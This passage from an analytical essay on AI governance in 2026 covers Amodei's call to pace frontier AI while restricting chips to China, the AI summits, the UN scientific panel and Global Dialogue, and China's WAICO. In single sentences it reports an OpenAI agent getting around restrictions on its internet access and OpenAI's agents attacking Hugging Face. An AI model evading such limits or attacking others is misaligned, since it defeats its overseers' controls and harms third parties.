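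In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the companies police it. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and about to go public, so common limits could protect its position. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits but a weaker reason to reject them, because a rule that helps the leader can still prevent an accident.

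### Slowing down while holding China back

Along with his appeal for a slowdown, Amodei asked that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against smuggling, rented computing abroad and distillation. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought widening the lead over three to five years would create more room to negotiate limits later.

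Beijing objected within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, according to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. In comments to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants Beijing's help with safety while denying it the chips to build advanced AI.

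China has an interest in making this objection because it wants the chips, but the difficulty is real, since Amodei was asking China to accept limits that would keep it behind the United States. He also claimed that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", which was hard to reconcile with his own account of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether a lead allows a country to slow down

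Amodei argues that a lead lets the leader slow down and that it makes the follower more willing to slow down too. The model by Roussel and colleagues can separate these two claims. The figures below come from the paper's formulas for the winner-takes-all version of the model, with a 15 per cent risk from racing. *C* again measures how much worse a catastrophe is than being dominated.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses against a racing rival if *C* is above | Risk of catastrophe if only the leader pauses | Follower joins the pause if *C* is above |
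|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 8.9 | 12% | 1.6 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 6% | 3.6 |
| 98% | Pauses at any *C* | 1% | 4.1 |

A wide lead lets the leader pause, as Amodei wants. With a 98 per cent chance of winning, it can do so even if it thinks a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, and the follower's haste causes little danger because the follower seldom wins. But a wide lead also makes the follower less willing to pause. It would almost certainly lose a careful contest, so it has little to lose by racing, which quadruples its small chance of winning.

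If the loser could count on receiving 30 per cent of the winner's gains, the follower in the last row would join the pause once *C* passed 2.6 instead of 4.1. Amodei's 2024 offer to share the benefits of AI would therefore do more than the lead itself to win China's agreement, provided China believed the offer, which chip controls make harder.

The model also leaves out war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns, as Katzke and Futerman do, that Beijing might attack before an American lead became overwhelming. On this view, seeking a lead could prevent the slowdown it was supposed to allow. The danger would be greatest if Beijing believed the lead would become permanent, as Amodei had suggested in early 2025.

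His timetable is another weakness. Amodei wanted one or two extra years for safety research, but according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months in his November essay. By his own rule, democracies could not slow down enough on their own. In May, Anthropic had argued that tighter controls and an end to distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover the delay he wanted. But widening the lead would take years, and he expected dangerous systems within one year.

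Chip controls are therefore better justified as a way to buy time than as a way to win China's cooperation. The agreements Amodei would seek first, such as the ban on AI help for biological weapons, do not require widening the lead over China or slowing its progress.

A slowdown might also shrink the lead less than he feared. Arbel and Tokson point out that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals, so a leader who slows down may slow them too. Slower American laboratories would give Chinese developers fewer new methods to copy and weaker models to learn from, although the effect would fade as those developers came to rely on their own research.

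### What companies have done alone

Both leading American companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for rivals. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September it paused most other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported.

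In November, without a particular incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and barred itself from using any new model that advanced the frontier to develop later ones for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei (2026) announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still called for "holding the line on export controls" and rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

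He also admitted that a company in the lead has more influence over its competitors' safety practices but speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as its race to be responsible.

These pauses show that companies will give up some speed without a treaty, even in a close contest, but not that one company's restraint leads others to hold back. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The delays were also short. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shortest delay that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the danger.

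## The AI summits and the United Nations process

Governments began meeting about the dangers of advanced AI almost three years before Amodei asked them to help slow it down. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). That November Britain hosted the first of four international AI summits, none of which produced a binding declaration. The number of countries signing the main declaration grew from 28 at the first summit to 86 at the fourth, while the subject moved from catastrophe to investment and access.

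### Four summits

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the European Union (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called for AI that is safe and human-centric "for the good of all". It also acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Chambers reported in Technology Record.

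China had accepted that there was a common danger, but it took no part in the more practical agreement of the following day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten other governments, the EU and ten AI companies that agreed to work together on testing new models.

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU added innovation and inclusion to the existing aim of safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out what level of risk from AI would be severe. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. No other summit came closer to a promise that might slow a developer down, but each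 company set its own limit and judged whether it had crossed it.

The French hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) described the major powers as diverging from each other and from the summits' original mission.

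The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. This was a fair description of the declaration, though critics suspected that Britain was really following the United States.

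A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, according to ThePrint. Its seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Before the summit, the Council of the EU circulated a draft that opened with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as bringing large investments but fewer binding commitments.

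| Summit | Main subject | Who signed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic risk from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU | None of the main powers present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, openness, sustainability | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
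| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth and development | 86 countries and 2 international organizations at first | None of the main powers |

The United States could sign the declaration in New Delhi without changing its position on regulation, because the text emphasized national sovereignty and required nothing that conflicted with American policy. The longer list of signatures is therefore weak evidence of growing cooperation. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration that imposes no duties, and other governments have nothing to verify.

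Each host also chose the subject that suited it. Britain had few leading AI companies but wanted to be the centre of AI safety, France wanted data centres, and India presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. But the hazards had become less theoretical over those years, so the shift reflected who took part more than any finding that the danger had passed.

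### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Two results of the early summits continued after the summits' focus changed. One was a group of government laboratories that test AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million over two years, and the United States and Japan soon set up their own. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

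Members run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. The comparison can show that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Korean. If two institutes get different results in the same language, one of the tests is unreliable. A company also benefits if several governments accept the same test. China is not a member, but it can use the published methods.

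In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its laboratory the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added task of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The network changed its name in December to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, calls the network one of the summits' most tangible innovations.

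The testing continued under the new names. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped the work survive in Washington, where the word was associated with regulation. But the institutes still depend on companies to give them access to models, and they cannot stop a release.

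### A report that both sides can read

The other lasting result was the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Britain funds it, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. The report summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which precautions work. It also describes where experts disagree, but does not recommend policies.

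Rival governments can take part in such a report without trusting each other or promising anything. The report could still affect a race, because good evidence that the winner might lose control of its AI would make racing less attractive to both sides. But the experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and a government that wants to race can cite that disagreement.

The first full edition described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules against a danger that never appears, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prepare.

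### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The host of each summit decided whom to invite. In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to set up two bodies open to every country, and in August 2025 the General Assembly settled the details without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to civilian AI, which excludes military AI, the subject on which rival states may most need an agreement.

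The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their main task is to publish an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarizing existing research. The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or demand data from a company.

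The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss the panel's report and other matters. Its two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue, like the UN's Internet Governance Forum, makes no rules. The resolution provides no new budget for either body. It directs the UN to staff them from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, which donors must make public.

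More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. When the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as the Associated Press reported in The Republic. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

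The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

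The American complaint is wrong about the panel's powers, since a body that can only summarize research cannot stifle anything, but it makes more sense as a worry about what may follow. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, also writes reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and governments agreed on a climate treaty four years later. The 2025 resolution asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. A government that opposes global rules has a reason to object early, while the bodies are still weak.

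The United States does support some international cooperation on AI. Since December 2025 it has led Pax Silica, a group that works to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that the group had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The United States has more control in this group, where it decides who belongs, than in the General Assembly, where it has one of 193 votes.

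### What happened in Geneva

The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The report also restates the evidence dilemma almost exactly, which is unsurprising because Bengio chairs both projects.

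It also reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair, said the UN should start turning AI into "a global public good", according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). He did not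 explain how closed models and scarce chips could be part of that public good.

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the panel has a three-year term but that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

### Company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that competing countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

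Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he repeated his call for a ban on AI help with biological weapons and asked for common testing standards, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Governments could start on most of these measures without a world regulator. Britain and France supported international action, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger rules, emergency procedures and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios opposed a global regulator and said governments should build their own expertise and share best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that the United States would keep its lead over China.

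The setting mattered because the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto those decisions, as the Soviet Union could in 1946. Other countries can outvote the two AI powers only in the General Assembly, which cannot compel them to do anything. The UN can therefore limit advanced AI only as far as the United States and China already agree. The company heads took little risk in asking for rules that their own government was certain to oppose, although a public request makes it harder for them to resist such rules later.

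### The complaint about access

For many governments, the more immediate problem is that they have too little AI. Tammsaar told UN News that developing countries fear falling too far behind to ever catch up (allAfrica, *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*). His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said some countries still struggle with internet connections. Talk of pausing the most capable models offers such countries little, and may even sound like a reason to keep the technology from them, especially after the Biden administration tried to cap chip imports for about 120 countries.

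The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result suggests that the summits' shift in focus from risk to access came more from governments than from the public campaigns around the summits.

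In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat, attributes part of the problem to describing AI as a race. He argues that a story about two competitors leaves no role for other countries, and that the people telling it are mostly Western. He also gives a practical reason to include more countries, which is that a system trained by and for people in California is unlikely to work the same way in Cameroon. He notes that Kenya and Rwanda have passed laws to keep certain data under local control, while India and Brazil have written national strategies around needs such as farming and health care.

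Access to AI can make countries dependent on foreign suppliers. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans to spread AI rely on investment and expertise from the same large companies whose power concerns the panel. If a health ministry runs its clinics on a rented American model, the supplier can raise the price and Washington can change the export rules. The panel partly anticipates this problem in its report, which attributes the AI divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in their access to it. Few countries can afford to build that capacity alone, which gives both AI powers an opportunity to extend their influence. The United States promotes packages of American technology, and China is founding its own AI organization.

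The complaint is a good reason to add access to the agenda, but not to drop risk from it. A country without data centres would still suffer from a pandemic that someone elsewhere had designed with AI, and would suffer more if its health system were weak. Poorer countries also have no vote on the safety rules of the companies that could cause such a disaster, so they have more reason than most to want international rules.

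### Standstill or quiet progress

Chatham House, a research institute in London, concludes that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions on global AI governance to a "standstill". Neither power can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to let others regulate them. China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to secret model weights and training methods. Middle powers have become less willing to press for strict rules because they fear losing access to the technology. The UN has no means of enforcement, and its search for consensus tends to produce texts weak enough for everyone to sign.

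A further obstacle is that regulators lack the computers and staff to examine private companies' models independently. Chatham House says major laboratories spend more in a single week than the £100 million Britain allotted to its safety institute over two years. It expects durable governance only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly politically worse than coordinating.

Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that describing AI development as a race obscures cooperation during the same years. His project at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents from a decade of work by international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. He found that these bodies were arriving at similar priorities, such as accountability for decisions made by algorithms, data protection and help for workers whose jobs change. He had expected the rivalry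 between Washington and Beijing to have split them into camps.

The bodies differ in their methods. On transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC wants officials to approve the use of AI in advance, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turobov regards these approaches as "functionally equivalent" because they all let people examine and challenge an AI system's decisions. If governments accept this, they can cooperate without adopting identical laws. He also expects the arrangement to last because the bodies reached it separately in response to common problems, and because it does not depend on one treaty or on good relations between two leaders. The principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 were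 voluntary, but by 2024 they had become a common reference for national strategies.

His evidence is what organizations have written, and organizations with similar documents can act very differently. The equivalence is also weaker than he suggests. Someone who learns that an algorithm rejected her loan application can complain, but an official's approval of the system two years earlier gives her no chance to do so.

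The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of AI governance. None of the shared priorities Turobov lists would limit how fast a laboratory trains its next model or let a foreign inspector see it. Chatham House is mainly concerned with rules that would, and the record supports its verdict, since four summits and two UN bodies have not produced one. Even the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first legally binding AI treaty, deals with human rights and democracy and does not specifically address the risk of extinction. Turobov has the better case on the everyday use of AI in hiring, lending or public services. The vote on the scientific panel also supports him, since nearly all US allies were willing to go ahead without the United States.

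Chatham House's forecast about a crisis has had one partial test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by late September the head of OpenAI and a founder of Hugging Face had both addressed the Security Council. No binding agreement followed. The White House signed a voluntary accord with American companies, and Washington and Beijing discussed a bilateral system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

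## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, nine days after the UN's first Global Dialogue ended in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organization a year earlier. It hosts WAICO and keeps the official record of which countries have joined. China, which was in second place in AI at the time, has gone further than any other leading AI power in officially presenting AI as a shared human project.

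### From a speech to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road construction programme. China later submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). It describes AI governance as a task for every country and one that affects the fate of all humanity. The initiative calls for governments to keep AI under human control, assess its risks and give developing countries a larger say, and for the UN to discuss setting up an international institution.

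The initiative also opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep other countries from developing AI. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before the speech. Xi's officials must have written the text earlier, but the United States had introduced its first controls a year before, and the passage was plainly about them. Chinese officials have complained for years that the United States stretches "national security" to cover ordinary trade. China's call for a shared project was therefore also an argument, from the start, for ending restrictions on China.

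In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published "Winning the Race". The same day, his government's AI conference in Shanghai issued an action plan, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the plan, AI "can also be an international public good". Its thirteen points include data centres and clean power, open-source software, shared data, common technical standards, training and safety testing. The plan also supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

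The American plan directs American agencies, while the Chinese plan is addressed to all governments and binds none of them, including China's. The two are therefore not directly comparable as statements of how each country sees AI. China's instructions to its own officials came a month later in the "AI Plus" programme, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027.

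### What members have agreed to

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its role is to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, lists more practical work: harmonizing technical standards, making systems from different suppliers work together and supporting open-source software.

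Kazakhstan published a notice about the draft agreement before signing. According to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, the members would also develop common approaches to safety, but only for civilian AI. The UN's two new bodies are also limited to civilian AI. A third account, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, adds that the members would coordinate national strategies and work together on research and education.

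None of these accounts mentions inspectors, limits on training or penalties. They also leave out the governing bodies, voting rules and budget, which would show who controls the organization. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier, the most important decisions need three quarters of the votes. China holds a little over a quarter, so it can block them alone. If WAICO's votes depend on contributions, China could have a similar veto. If each country has one vote, the smaller members could outvote China, although a host that paid most of the costs would still have great influence over staff and projects.

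After signing a treaty, a government usually has to approve it at home before it becomes binding. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first member to do so and that preparations for full operations were continuing. Russia's government followed later that month. Клерк.ру says both the agreement and Russia's decree took effect on 26 November, so the date may mark only Russia's acceptance.

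### Who joined and who stayed out

No country had publicly committed to joining before the signing, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The names of the first 29 signatories come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The site mostly covers cars and gadgets, but its list matches Reuters' regional totals. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed two weeks later.

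| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
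| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the total was 38. The 37 in the table do not include the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. India's absence is the most awkward for Beijing, because India also claims to speak for developing countries and had hosted the AI summit in New Delhi five months earlier. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had secured American promises of advanced chips, are missing too.

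The members joined from very different positions. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American sanctions and have few other sources of advanced technology. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can buy from both China and the United States, so for them WAICO is an extra option. Kenya also belongs to the network of government testing institutes that includes Britain and the United States. Since November 2026, American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. These three signed four months before that rule, so it cannot explain why they joined, but it gives them a reason to keep a second supplier.

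### Xi's offer and the UN's welcome

Xi opened the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning the world's developing countries. China also promised those countries 5,000 AI training places. If the other 37 members shared them equally, each would get about 135.

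That would be enough to train the staff of a regulator or a small research centre, but far from enough to start an industry. One advantage of training over donated equipment is that engineers keep their skills if their country later changes suppliers. But they still need computers, and China itself is short of advanced chips.

Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) quotes a passage in which Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability. He promised better laws and ethical principles to keep it under control, but did not propose slowing down. American companies say similar things about their own work, and a competitor could take this position while still racing.

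António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Xinhua reported that he also said AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table." His presence gave the organization some legitimacy that China could not have supplied. But he can't commit the UN's members, and only about a fifth of them belong to WAICO, so it does not give every nation a seat. His remarks more clearly supported wider participation, which he had long pursued through the UN, than China's leadership of it.

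### Open models as diplomacy

China's best evidence that it means to share AI is the AI models its companies have already given away. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell it. Alibaba has published dozens of models, and in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models at the time. A health ministry in Zambia could download such a model, train it further on local languages and medical records, and run it on its own servers, where the developer could not raise the price or cut off access.

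This benefits China too. Programmers who build on a Chinese model tend to stay with its later versions, and a government that has used one safely for two years may be less convinced by warnings about Chinese technology. WAICO could spread the models further by training officials to use them and writing standards that suit them. Beijing would gain influence without owning or operating anything abroad.

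The companies had commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. They were trying to win users from better-known American competitors, and a company without enough chips to serve the whole world can let customers run its model themselves. These reasons could disappear if Chinese companies took the lead. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which it released in September 2025. American companies have also published weights, and the Trump administration encourages this, so openness alone does not distinguish the two countries.

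Published models also carry Chinese rules abroad. R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or gave official answers to them. Because the weights were public, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain the model within weeks to answer such questions. Criminals can likewise remove the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Open weights therefore help with unequal access but make misuse harder to control.

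### Where China keeps control

China directs its AI industry far more than the United States does. In *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, Zhang (2026), a researcher at the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, writes that Beijing has always treated AI as a strategic capability that should serve national development. State direction is compatible with treating AI as a shared project, since governments often pay for public goods, but it means a company can keep publishing its work only as long as the government approves. Zhang also notes that Washington is moving closer to this model, with OpenAI reportedly discussing a 5 per cent stake for the US government.

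Beijing's record on military AI is less cooperative. In its 2023 initiative, China asked major powers to be prudent in developing it. But Chinese military planners have been preparing for "intelligentized" warfare since at least 2019, and in September 2024 China declined to endorse a non-binding document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. This record shows that China's shared project does not extend to its armed forces, and WAICO is formally limited to civilian AI. The United States is also building AI weapons, so China is not necessarily the more dangerous of the two.

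Rare earths are a harder test because China leads the industry, refining about nine tenths of the world's supply. These metals go into the magnets in motors, disk drives and chipmaking machines. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value. It would consider applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The ministry claimed authority over goods made abroad, as Washington does with chips made in Taiwan.

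China suspended these rules within weeks as part of a truce with Trump. Its officials could reasonably say they were responding to American controls, and the threat did help win concessions. Still, the initiative had condemned the use of unilateral measures to disrupt AI supply chains, and Beijing was willing to use them when it had the means. But China sells solar panels, another product in which it leads, to almost anyone, because it gains more from selling them than from withholding them.

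At home, the Chinese government has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies are to test each model with questions it should refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in these documents it also includes the security of the Communist Party's rule.

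WAICO wants to harmonize standards, but Brazil and Belarus could both agree to "safe" AI while meaning different things by it. Both would benefit from a common test for dangerous help with pathogens. But if a common test counted criticism of a government as a safety failure, it would mainly help governments that want to silence critics, and such governments make up a good part of WAICO's membership.

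### An offer, a bid for influence, or both

Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, presents WAICO as a sincere offer. In Tsinghua CISS's essay, Xiao contrasts treating AI as a strategic asset behind export controls with treating it as a global public good, and cites the training places and WAICO as examples of the second approach. Several facts support Xiao's view. China has asked for more help for developing countries since 2023, before its own models were competitive. Its models are useful and free. Governments that sent views to the UN before the Geneva meeting put building capacity first, so China is offering something they asked for.

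Xiao wrote the essay for China Watch, a think tank backed by the state newspaper China Daily. The essay criticizes the use of AI as a strategic asset but doesn't mention China's own export controls or military programme. A reader could not explain the events of October 2025 from this essay alone.

On the more suspicious reading, China wants influence because it is behind the United States, above all in computing power. It would gain from weaker export controls, from rules that the United States does not write and from having a large group of governments agree with it at the UN. WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai, China's custody of the treaty and its likely role as main funder all fit this reading. The timing also fits, since the initiative and the action plan each came a few days after an American move.

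This reading explains much of what Beijing gains from WAICO but little of what the other members gain. Indonesia and Brazil bargain with both powers and did not need to join to please China. A self-interested offer can also benefit those who accept it. The United States paid to rebuild Western Europe after 1945 partly to keep it out of the Soviet sphere, and Europeans still gained factories from the aid.

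Zhang argues that both powers' approaches grow out of their strategic interests, and that most developing countries want affordable tools and the freedom to deal with both sides. This view fits the evidence best. China is sharing what it can give away with little loss and what wins it friends, and it keeps control where sharing would weaken its army, its bargaining position or the Party. American policy is similar, though the United States shares and withholds different things. Xi's private motives therefore matter less to a member than the terms it gets. A country that depends on a Chinese company for its servers, updates and engineers has exchanged an American supplier for a Chinese one, while a country that can run an open model on servers it controls has gained something lasting.

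Two signs of WAICO's direction will be its voting rules and whether its staff can publish a finding that embarrasses a Chinese company.

### What WAICO could do about dangerous systems

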